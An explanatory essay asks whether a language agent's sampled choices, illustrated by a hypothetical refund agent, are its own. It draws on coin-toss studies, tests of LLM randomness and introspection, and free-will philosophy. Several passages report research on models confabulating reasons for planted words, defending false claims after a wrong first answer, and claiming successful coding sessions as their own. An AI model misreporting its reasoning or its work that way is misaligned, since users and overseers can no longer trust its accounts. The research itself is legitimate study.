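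The critics held the judge responsible for using the coin, even though the coin had determined the number of days. Probably nobody would have objected if he had simply said "20 days" without much thought. Keren and Teigen remark that the public wants rulings to look carefully considered, whether or not the judge's reasoning amounts to more than a mental coin toss.

Their experiments found the same reluctance in other people. In one, 119 students read about a hospital with one intensive care place and two accident victims, an old woman and the young man who had caused the crash. One group judged whether the arguments for saving one patient were stronger than those for saving the other. Another group chose between saving the woman, saving the man and tossing a coin. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a question about fairness, and again with a kidney transplant.

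| Scenario | Judged the arguments equally strong | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| One intensive care place, two accident victims | 59% | 17% |
| The same, with a question about fairness | 76% | 36% |
| One kidney, two patients | 53% | 26% |

Many people evidently accept that the reasons are balanced but still don't want a coin to break the tie. Elster attributes this kind of reluctance to a preference for "the rituals of reason" over admitting that reason can't settle the choice. He cites a similar point from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who imagined a congressional investigation into a military commander whose ruinous strategy had come from a throw of the dice. Game theory might support using dice, but the investigators would be unlikely to accept that as a defence.

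A language agent that writes out its reasoning can satisfy this demand for reasons even though its decision still depends on chance. In the two-step example, a customer who reads "The policy covers this" just before her refund sees what looks like a reasoned decision. She doesn't know that the phrase had a probability of only 0.55, or that the likely alternative would almost certainly have led the agent to deny the refund.

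### Do people do what the coin tells them?

A coin toss settles what a person does only if they follow it. In a working paper, the economist Steven Levitt (2016) measured how often people do. His website tossed a virtual coin for people struggling with a decision, such as whether to leave a job, end a relationship or go on a diet. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant leaving things as they were. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year.

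Two months later, about 63% of the people who answered a survey had done what the coin indicated. A coin that everyone ignored would still match people's actions half the time, so if everyone either followed the coin or did what they would have done anyway, about 26% followed it. After adjusting for other differences between people, Levitt found that those who got heads were 24.9 percentage points more likely to make a change. On important questions, only 56% of actions matched the coin, so by the same reasoning about 12% of people followed it.

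So most participants acted as they would have without the toss. Even among those who had said beforehand that they were certain to make a change, fewer than half did so after tails, but about a fifth of those who got heads also didn't change. Levitt thinks the coin's measured influence is probably an upper limit, because the site attracted people who liked the idea of tossing a coin, and those who followed the coin were somewhat more likely to complete the survey.

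People can also toss a coin without meaning to obey it. In studies described in Uni Nova's *How tossing coins can help*, participants put together a five-course meal and tossed a coin before each choice, knowing that the result was only an aid. Zollman quotes the Danish poet Piet Hein, who recommended tossing a coin because, while it is in the air, you suddenly know what you are hoping for. You can then ignore the coin. Used this way, the toss reveals a preference the person already had, and the decision is the person's own.

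### When people vary their own answers

Some people seem to randomise without a coin. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same questions several times. Some repetitions were far apart, while others were consecutive, and the researchers told participants about these consecutive ones in advance. A large majority gave varying answers in both cases.

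Their later article, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), describes two common explanations for such behaviour, that people's preferences change or that people make mistakes. Neither seems natural when someone knowingly answers the same question three times in a row. *Deliberately Stochastic* suggests that these participants varied their answers on purpose. It also cites an experiment in which a large fraction of people chose a lottery between the available options instead of taking one of them.

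*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the main finding and could not attribute it to task difficulty or mental overload. People varied their answers more systematically when prominent features of the options, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, conflicted. But the motive is still disputed. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* tested three explanations of why people choose mixtures. A tendency to choose differently from one occasion to the next accounted for most of these choices, while a taste for mixing or an inability to compare the options accounted for few.

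The experiment resembles rerunning the refund agent on the same complaint, except that the participants remembered their previous answers. Someone who took the safe gamble first and the risky one second may have been deliberately spreading the risk over the series. The refund agent can't do this across reruns, because each one starts from the same context with no record of the others.

### The coin-tosser and the network

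The ordinary coin toss consists of several steps, and in the refund agent they fall to different parts of the program or to people outside it:

| Step | Person with a coin | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use chance | The person | The developer or provider |
| Setting the odds | The person, usually by taking a fair coin | The network, with adjustments from the temperature and any cuts |
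| Matching results with actions | The person | The order of the token list |
| Producing the result | The coin | The sampler and the random number generator |
| Going along with the result | The person, who can refuse | The program, which adds the token to the context automatically |

The person appears in every row but one, so it seems natural to say the decision is still theirs. Shao's point about Harvey Dent and the complaint against the judge both depend on these other steps. The network appears only in the row about odds.

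The network can respond to the result of a draw, but only in a limited way. A model that is still reasoning may reverse what it has just written, but any reversal requires further draws. If the token completes a command, the surrounding code may carry it out before the network computes anything more. Levitt's participants, by contrast, could look at the coin, think about it for two months and then do the opposite.

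The network is more like an official who awards points to medical school applicants for a weighted lottery. Somebody else decided to hold the lottery and runs the draw. Over many years, the official greatly influences who becomes a doctor. But if an applicant with 30 points wins a place, the official neither picked that applicant nor decided to leave the matter to chance.

If the sampler is part of the agent, then the draw, the matching and the automatic acceptance of the result all happen inside the agent. The agent as a whole runs the lottery and acts on the result, much as the kicker does with the clock. But it can't ignore the result, as the kicker can by shooting the other way, unless its own text gives it a chance to reconsider before the code acts.

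## Does the network control the odds and recognise the result as its own?

Someone who tosses a coin can choose suitable odds and reject the result. The refund agent's network produces the odds of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, but it may not be able to aim for particular odds. It may also be unable to distinguish the sampler's words from words someone else typed in. If it can do both, it has a better claim to the choice than an official who only awards points for a lottery.

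### Asking for even odds

Gu and colleagues tested the first ability with a simulated security patrol. On each call, a model has to inspect one of four servers, A to D. An attacker who has studied the model's habits then attacks one server, and succeeds unless the model is inspecting it. As with the penalty kick, the model does better if it is unpredictable. If it inspects each server with probability 0.25, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time, whichever server they attack. If the odds are uneven, the attacker attacks the server that the model inspects least and succeeds more often.

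The instructions told the model the solution, which was to select each server with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini-3.1 Pro inspected server C 70.0% of the time, B 29.7%, A 0.2% and D 0.1%. An attacker who always chose D would have succeeded 99.9% of the time. The best attack on Gemini-3.5 Flash had the same success rate, and the best attack on Gemini-3 Flash succeeded 96.6% of the time.

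The sampler worked correctly in these calls, drawing tokens in proportion to the probabilities it received. The skew came from the network and from the reasoning it had helped to write. A model can therefore state the right odds while its network produces quite different ones. If the refund agent told the manager that it refunds half of all such complaints, nothing would make that statement depend on the 0.62.

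Post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to make the skew worse. In Gu and colleagues' random-digit test, OLMo3-7B became more skewed after post-training, and Qwen3-8B changed even more, with two of the ten digits sharing about 97% of its probability. But the pretrained models' flatter odds aren't good evidence of control either. A text predictor will spread its probability widely if it can't predict which digit comes next, whether or not anyone has asked for even odds.

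Some of the biases depended on irrelevant details. A model asked to pick evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire" favoured "up", but when the list began with "up, down", it favoured "left" and "right". With written reasoning switched off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time it had to pick a number from 1 to 100.

Changing the temperature doesn't solve the problem. If the patrol's percentages had been the probabilities of a single draw, a temperature of 2 would have raised server D's probability from 0.1% to only about 2.2%, and the attacker would still have succeeded about 97.8% of the time. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 10 on their sampling tasks, and the results still failed statistical tests. The models also often failed to put their answers in the required format, because a high temperature makes the odds more even for every token in the reply.

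### Giving the model a random number

The same models do much better when they are given a random number. In one example, Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. The model carried out the sampler's procedure in words, dividing the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, finding that the number fell in the fifth, and answering "purple". Models could also follow uneven odds this way, such as 0.2 for left, 0.4 for right, 0.3 for up and 0.1 for down.

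| How the model gets its random values | What happened |
|---|---|
| It picks one value per call | Strong preferences for certain values |
| It sees all its earlier picks | Fairly even digits, but it tends to move away from the last one |
| It writes 1,024 values in one reply | Sometimes fairly even, but some lists repeat every ten values |
| It writes and runs code | Reliable only if the code sets a fresh seed each time |
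| It works through a generator's code by hand, from a supplied seed | Qwen3-8B gets 97.5% of digits right and Qwen3-1.7B gets 21.3% |
| It converts a supplied random number | Digits pass a statistical test for Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more |

When a model had to make up its own seed, it chose some seeds more often than others, and the bias returned. The models can apply stated odds to a random number, but they can't reliably produce one.

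If the shop that wanted a human employee to check about 8% of complaints wrote "escalate 8% of complaints at random" in the agent's instructions, the network probably wouldn't give "escalate" a probability of 0.08. The shop could instead add a random number between 0 and 1 to each context and tell the agent to escalate if the number is above 0.92. If the number were 0.95, a capable network would give "escalate" a probability close to 1, and the sampler's draw would have almost no effect on the choice.

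The agent would then be more like the kicker who glances at a clock. The network would read the random result and match it to an action, whereas otherwise the order of the token list determines that match. The network could also ignore the number if it had a good reason to, such as a note that an employee had already checked the case.

The network's ordinary odds respond to relevant facts. Attaching a receipt, for example, raised the probability of "refund" from 0.62 to 0.80. So the models' inability to hit a particular number on request doesn't mean the network has no control over its ordinary odds. People are also bad at producing random sequences in their heads, which is one reason they use coins.

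### Can a model tell its own temperature?

To control the odds fully, a network would also have to allow for the temperature, which changes them after the network has finished its calculation. Comșa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), looked at whether a model could work out its own temperature. When asked directly, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 usually answered that it had no temperature. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains for love and answered "HIGH".

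Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection. They define a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Here the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the answer. They don't count a report from a Gemini model that wrote a poem about elephants, then described its creative process and said it had read the poem aloud several times. The model can't read aloud, so it was probably imitating how people describe their writing.

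In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) find this definition too weak. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake, the person can correctly report a fever, but only by reading what anyone else could read. Song and colleagues require a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this privileged access with hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour.

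Song and colleagues repeated the elephant test on four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, but varied the prompt to ask for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

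This is understandable, because the network never receives the temperature and could learn about it only from the drawn tokens. One token usually provides little information. Suppose the refund agent's temperature is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. If the sampler draws "refund", the temperature is only 62% likely to be 0.5, since "refund" has a probability of 0.80 at 0.5 and 0.49 at 2. Drawing "escalate" is more informative and makes a temperature of 2 about 93% likely. This inference requires the network's probabilities, which someone who sees only the text does not know. A model that used those probabilities to report its temperature could therefore pass Song and colleagues' test.

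Networks do seem to carry some of the necessary information. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found patterns of activity in Llama-3.1-70B that track how surprising the latest token was, given the network's earlier predictions. Pushing this activity towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next token, and pushing it towards low surprise lowered it. Even without post-training, the model's predictions became more certain as it generated text at a low temperature and less certain at a high one. So the temperature can influence the network's later odds through the tokens the sampler draws, even if the model can't report the temperature.

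### A word put in the model's mouth

Recognising a result is a separate ability from setting its odds. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this recognition in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey asked a model which word a sentence brought to mind, filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, and then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

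A model could reach that answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely response. It could also use what its network had computed before the planted word appeared, because the network keeps results from earlier tokens. To test whether those earlier results mattered, Lindsey recorded the network's typical pattern of activity for "bread" and added it while the model was reading the sentence, without changing the text of the conversation.

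With the pattern in place, Claude Opus 4.1 became less likely to call the word an accident. It also made up reasons why bread had come to mind. In one conversation, it noticed its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it, but in another, about a different word, it confidently defended its explanation.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, Lindsey added the pattern for an unrelated word to check that the effect didn't come from disturbing the network in general. Adding the right pattern only after the planted word, during the question about it, didn't have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on what its network had represented before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and weaker in most other Claude models.

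Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable. In a separate test, a researcher added a concept to a model's activity, and the model had to notice the addition and name the concept before mentioning it in any other way. Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. Lindsey also requires the internal state to affect the report without passing through the model's sampled output, which would rule out the elephant sentences.

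Several later studies have looked more closely at added concepts, though not at planted words:

- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models often notice that something is odd without knowing what it is. Qwen3-235B detected an added concept in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on where in the network the researchers added it, but never named the right one in more than 13.9%. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time.
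- *Latent Introspection* describes a smaller Qwen model that denied in its replies that anyone had added a concept, while its internal activity showed clear signs of detecting one. Telling the model how AI introspection works raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.
- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the ability to detect added concepts comes from post-training rather than pretraining.

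Some of the positive answers may mean less than they seem to. In one of the settings where Lederman and Mahowald's test worked well, the altered Qwen model also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported added concepts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it detected something.

### Can the network tell a drawn word from a planted one?

The network can easily recognise "bread" as not its own because it would almost never have produced that word. The refund agent's "ask" is harder to judge. If an engineer types "ask" into the agent's reply instead of letting the sampler draw it, the context is exactly what it would have been after a draw, so the network's later calculations are the same too. The network can only estimate how likely it was to produce the word, and a probability of 0.30 means it could easily have done so.

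The value of this estimate as evidence depends on who might have planted the word and how they choose words. Suppose that people plant half of all replies, and that the network's own probability of "ask" stays at 0.30. If people pick from 1,000 words at random, a reply of "ask" is genuine with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.001), or more than 99%. If they always plant "ask", the probability is 0.30 / (0.30 + 1), or about 23%.

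Longer texts contain more clues about who wrote them. G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, as it read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The pretrained version of Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same entropy on its own answers as on other models', so the difference seems to come from post-training.

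G. and Lindsey also studied how a model reports whether someone else wrote the start of its answer. When they asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, it repeatedly named the same few foods, which suggests that it had a topic ready before the first word. When they started its answer with "Haggis is", it usually reported that someone else had written those words. If they replaced the stored activity from the original question with activity from a question about haggis, it accepted the words as its own. When it had freely answered the original question with another food, the same replacement made it deny writing its own answer.

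The swap worked even when made after the model had finished its answer. The model therefore seems to compare the text with its stored plan only when asked, rather than keeping a record of which words it wrote. Adjusting only the activity that tracks surprise didn't change the verdict, so the model's report uses a different mechanism from the one that makes it more certain about its own text.

A comparison like this checks whether an action fits what the network had prepared, so either of two prepared actions can pass. For the refund agent, it would catch "banana" but not "ask", which the network had given a substantial probability.

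### Disowning a text and resisting it

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted whole passages. They wrote harmless questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then planted text arguing for the other option, asked the model whether all the text was its own, and separately recorded whether it went back to its usual answer.

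Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the planted passages, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned a passage it had really written. With more explicit prompting, it recognised up to 95% of planted reasoning. But disowning a passage and resisting it often came apart:

| Where the planted text appeared | Disowned the text but followed it | Claimed the text but went back to its usual answer |
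|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| Written reasoning | 11% | 25% |

The style of the text mainly affected whether models disowned it, and the opinion it expressed mainly affected whether they resisted it. So a model can reject a result without attributing it to someone else, much as a person can regret something they know they said. It can also continue a text that it attributes to someone else.

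The claims of authorship were uneven. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the sessions it saw, including most of its own successful ones. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue a conversation containing a planted reply, the models almost never mentioned that anything was wrong. So a customer who reads an agent's smooth follow-up to its own action can't infer that the agent checked and approved the action.

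### When an action looks like evidence

A model that continues from its own action can also infer the wrong thing from it. Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind described this problem in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021). It arises when a model learns from people who had information the model lacks.

Suppose the shop's employees could look up a courier's damage report that doesn't appear in the chat logs, and the report confirmed the damage in 60% of cases. Employees refunded 95% of those customers and 12.5% of the others, so they gave refunds in 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.125, or 62%, of all cases. When a reader of the logs sees a refund, the probability that the report confirmed the damage rises from 60% to (0.60 × 0.95) / 0.62, or about 92%.

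A network trained on these logs would give "refund" a probability of 0.62 and learn the same inference. But when the agent's sampler draws "refund", nobody has looked at the courier's report, so the probability that the report confirms the damage is still 60%. If the network treats the drawn word as if an employee had written it, it may tell the customer that the courier has confirmed the damage. The draw would then produce a false belief, or at least a false statement, as well as a refund.

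Ortega and colleagues' solution is for the model to treat its own actions as interventions, which change what happens next but give it no evidence about hidden facts that didn't influence them. To do this, the model must be able to tell its own actions from other people's. The pretrained Llama model showed little sign of doing this when it read its own text. Post-trained models do it to some extent, but G. and Lindsey didn't test whether this keeps them from drawing false conclusions from their own actions.

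### From defending errors to correcting them

Early chatbots often justified whatever they had written first. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a given number was prime. The models tended to answer yes or no straight away and then support wrong answers with further false claims. When the researchers presented these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could reject most of these claims, but their first word had led them to write explanations that fitted it.

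Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to reconsider. When Wang and colleagues planted unfinished reasoning for the option Opus 4.5 doesn't usually prefer, the model returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time. In the example about games, it continued the case for blockbusters, wrote "Actually though, wait", and settled on indie games. These questions have no correct answers, so the model was returning to a stable preference rather than correcting a mistake. Still, this is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues saw.

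An early draw affects the outcome less when the agent can reconsider. In the two-step refund example, the chance of a refund was 0.98 after "The policy covers this" and 0.05 after "The damage is unproven". Suppose the agent reconsiders half the time after writing the second phrase, and that reconsidering raises its chance of giving a refund to 0.98. The overall chance after that phrase becomes 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.52. The choice of phrase now changes the chance of a refund by about 47 percentage points instead of 93. Across all runs, refunds rise from 56% to 77%.

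The network gains influence in this case because it repeatedly makes the same outcome more likely. But each decision to reconsider still depends on the sampler's draw and has to come before the surrounding code acts.

### Endorsement or rationalisation?

Suppose the refund agent asks its question and later says it meant to. It might be endorsing the action, in which case it would have objected to a worse one. Or it might be rationalising, in which case it would have defended anything it found in its reply.

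Wang and colleagues' results count against pure rationalisation, because the models' later behaviour depends on what they would normally favour. Across eight models, the odds of moving away from planted text were between 6.5 and 32.4 times as high when the text opposed the model's usual preference as when it agreed. Lindsey's experiment with planted words suggests that the reasons a model gives are less trustworthy. Opus 4.1 explained why it had thought of bread, although the real cause was a pattern that Lindsey had added.

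People do this too. In experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose which of two photographed faces was more attractive, and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice and explained why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential 1977 account, which holds that people can detect that something unusual has happened in their minds but invent an explanation for it afterwards. Johansson's participants had chosen a face, though not the one they defended, so a made-up explanation doesn't show that the speaker made no choice.

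The refund agent's explanation can be accurate. If it says it asked because the customer sent no receipt, it cites something that did make the question more likely. But in a rerun that ended in a refund, the agent could say just as truthfully that it gave the refund because the shop's policy covers damaged goods.

The manager could test the agent's approval by showing it each possible action, with the rest of the context unchanged, and asking whether it wants to reconsider before the action is carried out. If it withdraws "escalate" but keeps both "refund" and "ask", its approval is meaningful because it rules out an action the sampler could have drawn. But the agent would have approved a refund as readily as a question, so its approval can't have determined which one the customer got.

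## Can an act that chance settles still be the agent's own?

If the refund agent would approve two actions equally, its approval can't determine which one it takes. Some philosophers think that people face such choices too, and that a decision can be a person's own even if nothing beforehand determined it.

Their arguments belong to the debate about free will. Determinism is the view that the state of the world at any moment, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism is true. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics, think people have free will and that it requires some of their acts to be undetermined.

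A familiar objection to libertarianism is that every event is either determined or random, and nobody is responsible for a random act. The philosopher David Wiggins replied that "random" can mean either that nothing determined the event or that the event was pointless, and that the first doesn't imply the second. If the refund agent's random numbers come from radioactive decay, and nothing determines them, then its draw of "ask" is random in the first sense. But asking a customer who sent no receipt still has a point, unlike replying "banana".

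Whether an undetermined act can be the agent's own may depend on where chance enters. Chance could come from outside the agent, affect only how the agent carries out a decision, influence what the agent considers beforehand, or be part of the decision itself.

### Chance outside the agent

Dennett (1978), in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, took up Wiggins's suggestion and tried to find a harmless place for chance. His first attempt is a machine called an answer box, which has Yes and No buttons and Yes and No pedals. Once a minute, a device driven by radioactive decay sets the display to show whether to use the buttons or the pedals. A person uses the box to answer ten easy questions, such as whether fish swim, for a reward.

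Because the movements are undetermined, even a physicist who knew everything about the person's body couldn't predict whether a finger or a foot would move. Over ten questions there are 1,024 possible sequences of fingers and feet. But the answers still make sense, and anyone who knows that the person understands the questions and wants the reward can predict all ten.

Dennett calls this a cheap trick, because the chance is entirely outside the person. The refund agent would be in the same position if the shop's payment system randomly told it to refund by card or by bank transfer. The network would receive the instruction as input, and the agent would give the refund either way.

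In the refund agent, the network finishes its calculation before the sampler's random draw picks the answer, whereas in the answer box chance comes first and the person responds to it. To work like the sampler, the answer box would have to press Yes or No for the person, with odds based on how strongly they favoured each answer.

### Chance in how the agent carries out a decision

Dennett next considers chance inside the person. A shopper wants a can of tomato soup and has several hundred identical cans within easy reach. If an undetermined process in the shopper's nervous system settles which can they take, they still do exactly what they intended, which was to buy tomato soup. Such processes might cause tiny, unnoticed variations in the timing and style of almost everything people do.

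Predictions about what people do can hold despite such variations. In the summer of 1974, people could predict that Richard Nixon would resign as US president, that Senator Barry Goldwater would approve and that Gerald Ford would take over. They couldn't predict whether Nixon would mumble or tremble, but those details didn't affect the other predictions.

When the sampler picks "Hi" rather than "Hello" at the start of the refund agent's message, the draw resembles the choice of soup can only if nothing important depends on the word. Tokens that look trivial are sometimes forks. Dennett allows for this with human choices, saying that if the manner of Nixon's resignation had influenced someone else's decision, chance would have affected that decision too.

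Even where the match is good, it doesn't help much with the refund decision. Libertarians want people to be free to choose between buying the soup and stealing it, but here chance affects only which can of soup they take. If all the refund agent's draws were like this, the network would determine the action and the sampler only its phrasing.

### Chance in what comes to mind

Dennett's third placement of chance is the most important. People facing a serious decision rarely have time to think of everything relevant, and chance may partly determine which considerations occur to them. They then reject the irrelevant ones, weigh the rest and decide.

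In the example, Jones has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore College. Six considerations occur to her, about such things as salary, students and teaching load, and they favour Swarthmore. After accepting Swarthmore's offer by phone, she thinks of a seventh, which would have made her choose Chicago. Even someone who knew all her beliefs and preferences couldn't have predicted her decision without knowing what would occur to her. Yet either decision would have followed from reasons she could sincerely give.

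The two-step refund agent resembles Jones. Whether it draws "The policy covers this" or "The damage is unproven", its action almost always fits the reason it has just written.

Dennett gives six arguments for the model, and several carry over to language agents:

- Intelligence makes a difference, because the person's judgement determines which chance events affect the decision.
- Chance comes before the final judgement, so it doesn't overrule a conclusion that the person has already reached.
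- A partly random search may be an efficient way to decide under time pressure.
- Moral education can make some considerations more likely to occur to people without determining their decisions. Training does something similar to the refund agent's odds.
- People feel like the authors of their decisions because they select from what occurs to them. A geometry proof feels more like one's own work than a long division does, even if thousands of schoolchildren have found the same proof.
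- People also decide when to stop deliberating, and they accept responsibility for stopping.

The last point matters for an agent that reasons at length. Suppose that mentioning the missing receipt would make the refund agent more likely to ask, and that each line of reasoning has an independent 0.4 chance of mentioning it. The receipt will have come up in 40% of runs after one line and in 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, after three. Longer reasoning leaves less to chance, but the sampler also draws the token that ends the reasoning, so chance still affects how long it lasts.

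The comparison with Jones weakens here. In Dennett's model, chance supplies material and judgement then selects from it. But the refund agent's judgement itself consists partly of drawn tokens. If it writes "The damage is unproven, but the policy doesn't require proof", it seems to be weighing one consideration against another, yet the sampler drew the word "but". At each token, selection also comes before chance, because the network rules out "banana" and the sampler then picks from what is left.

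The agent also makes a random draw when it names the action. Dennett thinks it would be insane to want a coin flip after a person has finished deliberating. Yet 2 in 100 runs that reach "The policy covers this" end in something other than a refund. A developer could fix this by drawing the reasoning at random and using greedy decoding for the command. The agent would then always refund after the first phrase and never after the second, so refunds would fall only from 56% of runs to 55%. Almost all the chance would then come before the action, as in Dennett's model, but the sampler would still draw the reasoning that led to it.

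Other libertarians object to the model even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a similar theory by Alfred Mele, in which chance affects only which beliefs come to mind. Mele argues that this chance takes away little or no control, because people wouldn't control which beliefs come to mind even if determinism were true. But many libertarians conclude that a decision isn't up to someone if it isn't up to her whether a thought occurs to her and it isn't up to her that the thought leads to that decision. By this reasoning, the refund wouldn't be up to the agent if a phrase it didn't choose made the refund almost certain.

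Dennett, who isn't a libertarian, ends by noting that the model would work just as well with a computer's deterministic random number generator. Jones can claim the decision as her own because of how she uses the considerations, not because chance supplied them.

### Kane's competing efforts

Most libertarians put at least some chance in the decision itself. We can compare their theories with token sampling using a new complaint that gives the refund agent conflicting reasons. The policy says to trust regular customers, and this customer has shopped there for years. But it also says to ask for a photograph of damaged items above a certain price, and the kettle was expensive. The network gives "refund" and "ask" a probability of 0.5 each.

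In *Must Indeterminate Rational Actions Be Random?*, Anton (2025) calls a reason an "enough-reason" if someone could act on it as things stand, even though it doesn't guarantee that they will. A person can have enough-reasons for two actions that exclude each other. If a network's odds can reflect reasons, the long-standing custom and the price are both enough-reasons, for opposite choices.

Robert Kane's theory requires the agent to have been trying to make the choice, as well as having reasons for it. In *Libertarianism* (Kane 2009), a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and get help because of her conscience, and to go on because of her ambition. According to Kane, she is trying to make both choices at once. Each effort creates noise in her brain that makes the other less certain to succeed, so the outcome is undetermined. Whichever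 choice she makes, she has succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts.

Kane defends this with cases in which chance could have prevented an act but didn't. A husband arguing with his wife swings his arm at her glass table, and undetermined events in his nerves could weaken the blow. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying "Chance did it, not me". He wants only one outcome, so a failure would be mere chance. The businesswoman wants both to stop and help and to get to her meeting, so if she fails to stop, she still succeeds in getting to her meeting.

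The refund agent partly fits this picture. The two actions compete, since raising the score of one lowers the probability of the other. The conflict also leaves room for chance. If the policy didn't support asking at all, "refund" would have a probability close to 1, and the draw would almost never select anything else. But the conflict doesn't produce the random number, because the generator supplies one for every token, including those that are nearly certain.

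The husband's case also suggests a test, which is to remove the chance and see whether the agent would still have done the same thing. Without the disturbance in his nerves, the husband would still have broken the table, so he succeeded despite the disturbance. Without the draw, the refund agent with its original odds would always refund, so when it asks instead, it does so because of the draw. When the odds are even, removing the draw leaves a tie, so the agent would not have settled on either action.

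Critics have also objected that it is irrational for a person to try to do two incompatible things at the same time, and Gregg Caruso endorses this objection in *Kane is Not Able*. Kane's later account, in *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism* (2021), no longer requires two efforts at once. In his example, John needs money and is deciding whether to steal from a church poor box. When his reasons incline him towards stealing, he makes an effort to choose it, against the resistance of his conscience. If the effort fails, he has made no choice yet, not even the choice to be honest, and he may go on deliberating.

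John's failed effort postpones his decision. The same happens to a language agent if, at some point in its reasoning, the likely next tokens are "so", which leads to a refund, and "wait", which leads to more thought, and the sampler draws "wait". A draw between "refund" and "ask" is a weaker match, because the sampler always returns a token and so the draw can't fail as John's effort does.

Kane lists six things that are true of a person who makes such a choice. At the even fork, the refund agent meets few of them:

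| What is true of the person | The refund agent at an even fork |
|---|---|
| They succeed in an effort aimed at this choice, against resistance | The network scores both actions in the same calculation and isn't working towards either one |
| They knowingly make this choice rather than the other | The network receives the token only after the draw |
| They have the power to make the choice and use it | The program can carry out either action, but the draw determines which |
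| Their reasons incline them towards it without making it certain | The reasons for the two actions are equally strong |
| Nobody forces them | Nobody forces either token |
| They do it on purpose | Both actions serve the agent's task, but it had no intention to take one rather than the other |

Kane's account fits language agents least well on effort, which he describes as a process that keeps moving towards a goal by detecting and correcting errors. Calculating a single token doesn't do that. Generating a long run of tokens might, as when Claude Opus 4.5 continued planted reasoning and then returned to its usual preference. The effort would then be spread over hundreds of tokens, and no single draw would amount to a choice.

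Kane holds that people can act freely from a settled character, without chance in the act itself, if they helped to form that character through earlier undetermined choices, which he calls self-forming actions. The refund agent's draws don't change its network while it is working for the shop. Draws during training do, because rewarding a question makes the network more likely to ask questions later. But someone else designed the reward that turns such a draw into a lasting disposition.

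### Balaguer's torn decisions

Mark Balaguer's theory doesn't require the agent to make an effort, which makes it easier to apply to a single draw. It concerns torn decisions, in which a person has reasons for two or more options, feels that they are tied for best, and chooses without breaking the tie. Balaguer (2015), in *Determinism and its relevance to the free will question*, argues that if such decisions are undetermined in the right way at the moment of choice, they are free in the libertarian sense. Whether they are undetermined is a scientific question, and there is no compelling evidence either way.

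According to a review of Balaguer's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that these decisions would meet four conditions. They would be rational enough, the person would author and control them, the lack of a determining cause would produce or increase this control, and such control would be worth wanting. The third condition reverses the usual worry about chance. If the person makes the choice and nothing makes them choose as they do, the choice is more fully theirs than if a hidden cause had determined it.

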